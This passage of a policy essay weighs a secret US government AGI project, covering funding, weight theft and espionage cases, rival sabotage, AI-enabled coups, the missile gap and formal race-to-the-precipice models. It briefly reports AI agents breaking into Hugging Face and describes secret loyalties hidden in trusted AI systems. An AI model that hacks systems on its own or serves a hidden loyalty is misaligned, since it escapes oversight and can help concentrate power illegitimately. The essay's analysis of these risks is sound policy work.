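The need for funding is a weaker reason for a government project now than it was in the 1940s. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, or about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, a private data centre programme. The government could provide security clearances, counterintelligence and the power to make rivals cooperate, which companies lack.

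The forecast has been only partly right so far. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's expectation of AGI by 2027. AI has improved quickly since then, but a correct technical forecast would not make the political one correct. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening event, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push the government into action. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the main federal measures since then, including the Super Intelligence Force and the voluntary White House accord, have left development with the companies.

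President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The government compared it to the Manhattan Project at its launch, but its purpose differs from that of the proposed secret projects. The Energy Department is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one system. It is to train models for science and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

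The Genesis Mission includes some classified work because the laboratories also design nuclear weapons, but it does not merge the companies or take over their best models. The companies remain free to sell those models and compete with each other. The mission could still make a later national project easier by giving the government more computing power and experienced staff.

### Whether a government project could prevent theft

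The security argument is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case. A leading model costs billions to develop, and a single theft of its weights could erase a country's long lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted study of how to set up a national project, claims that all leading American laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

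RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

| Security level | Attacker | People and time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
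| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth security level while running a frontier model, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies can't defend against a determined state on their own. But agencies could help companies by vetting staff, sharing intelligence and testing defences, without taking over development. RAND also recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them, which companies can do themselves.

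Public evidence of theft mostly concerns insiders. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. He had copied files about the AI chips and data centres Google uses to train models into a notes program on his work laptop, then uploaded them to a personal account. The files did not include a frontier model's weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

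A case from autumn 2026 is less clear. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and concluded it had been there about two days. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with the government. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings there, but security cameras showed him nearby on several dates.

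Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. In October they argued that he was a danger to national security, partly because of his connections to the Saudi government, as Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. By late November they had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* adds that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

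OpenAI said in October that it had no sign of him improperly accessing or copying weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. If the allegation is true, the case shows that an employee with a small device could record a leading company's executives, but not that a foreign state was behind the recordings. Rooms approved for classified discussions normally ban personal electronics, so government rules would have made this method harder.

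Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but about a week later anyone could download it from file-sharing networks. No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed American model, though a state that succeeded would have reason to hide it.

Secrecy did not protect the original Manhattan Project from spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, so in 1945 the Soviet government knew more about the bomb than most of the elected officials who might have questioned the programme. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the project, and he suggests Senate confirmation for the leaders of an AI version.

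A closed site would also restrict who could work there. MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, found that in 2022 more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China (38%) than in the United States (37%). Strict vetting might exclude some spies, but it would also exclude or delay many people whose work has kept the United States ahead.

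### How rivals might react

Even a perfectly secure project could provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that supporters of an American Manhattan Project for AI wrongly assume China would wait while the United States gained permanent dominance. A state that expected to be dominated would have good reason to stop the project first. It could bribe staff to spoil a training run, use hacking to damage chips or power supplies, or bomb a data centre as a last resort. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because each side can wreck the other's attempt. It favours deterrence, controls on chips and weights, and investment in domestic industry instead.

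They also doubt that anyone could hide the project. Satellites can photograph the construction of a huge data centre, and intelligence services would notice if hundreds of well-known researchers suddenly moved to the desert. A rival would then know that a project existed, but not how far it had got or what it was for.

Supporters can reply that China would fear a private company on the verge of superintelligence just as much, and that a government could defend its data centres better. An attack on American soil could also start a war between nuclear powers, which should make China hesitate. These replies weaken the prediction of bombing more than that of hacking and sabotage, which states already use against each other without going to war.

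Aschenbrenner also proposes to reduce the fear through an alliance of democracies and an offer to share the peaceful benefits with other countries, including undemocratic ones. The United States would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them if they gave up their own projects. But a government can't easily prove what a secret system is for. Foreign inspectors would have to see enough of the project to believe the promise, which its security staff would resist because they would want to show as little as possible.

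### Who would control it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, from soldiers to officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work would remove this check. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them, someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking.

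A secret national project would make the third much more likely. The few officials in charge could ask the model how to weaken opponents, while courts, legislators and rival parties would have no comparable model to help them respond. The public got a limited version of Mythos Preview after about two months of restricted access, but a government that controlled every leading developer could keep its advantage for longer. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a one-year lead would give the government's model a time horizon eight times as long as anyone else's.

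Aschenbrenner replies that the danger of a coup already exists and would be worse in private hands. He argues that the American military could seize power today, and that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. Company boards have a much shorter record of restraining power. His concern about companies is reasonable, and Davidson and his colleagues also warn that a company's leaders could stage a coup.

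But his reply depends on people being able to refuse. He writes in a footnote that a chief executive might not need employees to cooperate in a coup, because AI would already do most of their work. The same would apply to a government once AI did much of the work of its soldiers and officials. Congressional oversight would help less than he hopes, because the people cleared to oversee secret programmes have been able to tell others very little.

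The two sides therefore disagree partly about what a project's rules could guarantee. Davidson and his colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, testing systems for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes the government has taken direct control and proposes seven safety features. Such measures could make a national project less dangerous, but they would also make it less exclusive, since Congress and the courts would need their own access to models and to people who understood them.

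Keeping several independent developers is a simpler protection against a coup, because a leader who controlled one of them would still face others with similar models. However, it gives spies more organisations to target and keeps commercial competition going.

### The missile gap

Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress. Governments that can't see a competitor's weapons may prepare for the worst case, as the United States did after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

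In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to deploy 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. American politicians warned of a "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

| Estimate or actual number | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
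|---|---|
| August 1958 estimate for 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 estimate for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate for that month | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual operational force in September 1961 | About 4 launchers |

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry was capable of, but many readers treated it as a forecast. Secret photographs from American U-2 spy planes, which had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, could have corrected them. The flights had found little sign of a large missile force, but they missed much of the country, and President Eisenhower would not reveal them to settle the dispute. From August 1960, satellites photographed far more territory, and estimates of the Soviet missile force fell.

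John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In early 1961 he sped up the Polaris submarine programme and expanded the capacity to build Minuteman missiles, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. The fear of a gap helped to start these programmes, and nobody cancelled them when the fear disappeared. But the mistaken estimate can't explain all of these weapons, because Congress, the armed services and manufacturers kept asking for them after analysts had corrected it.

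A secret AI project would create similar uncertainty. Analysts can use satellite images of a data centre's size and power supply to estimate how large a model its owner could train, but not how good the training methods are or whether the model works. At present China can learn a lot by testing the American models on sale, because the best internal models were probably only about two months ahead of them in early 2026. If public releases stopped, Chinese analysts would have to estimate American progress from chips and electricity, just as American analysts once estimated missiles from factory capacity. A rival could also underestimate the project, and might then see no reason to negotiate.

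### Two models of a race

The missile gap suggests that more information makes races safer, but this does not always hold in a mathematical model of AI development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

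A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for its rival to win, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.4, both know this, and e is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.2, and B could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. B would accept the high risk, since it gains nothing if A wins. A therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, accepting a 70% chance of disaster, because B can't beat the resulting score of 0.4 even with no safety.

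With e at 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. B could still win by choosing a level just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would also be just under 0.3, and it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting A win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the race is close and the rivals are bitter enemies.

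The paper compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows them all. Averaged over all possible capabilities, its formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ and e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
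| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher μ means that differences in capability matter more than the speed gained by skipping safety. In the last row, learning a rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because teams that discover they are close cut safety sharply, but in the middle row it lowers the risk. The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't even know their own capability, but a real project would have some idea of its own progress. The choice between secrecy and openness is therefore mostly between the last two columns, and neither consistently has the lower risk.

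Supporters of a national project can also cite the model, because fewer teams usually means less risk. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 1 and e is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 62% with five teams and 49% with two. But if merging American companies into one government project turned a commercial race into a military one and raised e to 1, the chance with the two remaining teams would be 67%, higher than with the original five.

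*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the older model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In the newer model, a higher score only improves a team's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model. Revealing capabilities makes closely matched rivals compete harder but gives unevenly matched ones less reason to take risks, so openness can reduce the overall danger when the second effect is stronger.

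Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a team gains by cutting safety. In the older model, if two teams are exactly level, a tiny cut takes one of them from an even chance of winning to certain victory. In a less decisive race, the same cut might raise its chance from 50% to 51%, which is rarely worth a greater risk of disaster. Both models assume a single winner and a simple trade-off between speed and safety. Their percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has tested either model against a real AI race.

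Which model applies depends on how much a short lead matters. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he is right, the race is highly decisive and therefore more dangerous, and a rival that learned it was only slightly behind would have the strongest reason to abandon safety. If short leads matter less, as they have so far with commercial AI models, sharing some information about capabilities is more likely to make the race safer, and a secret project would make such sharing harder.
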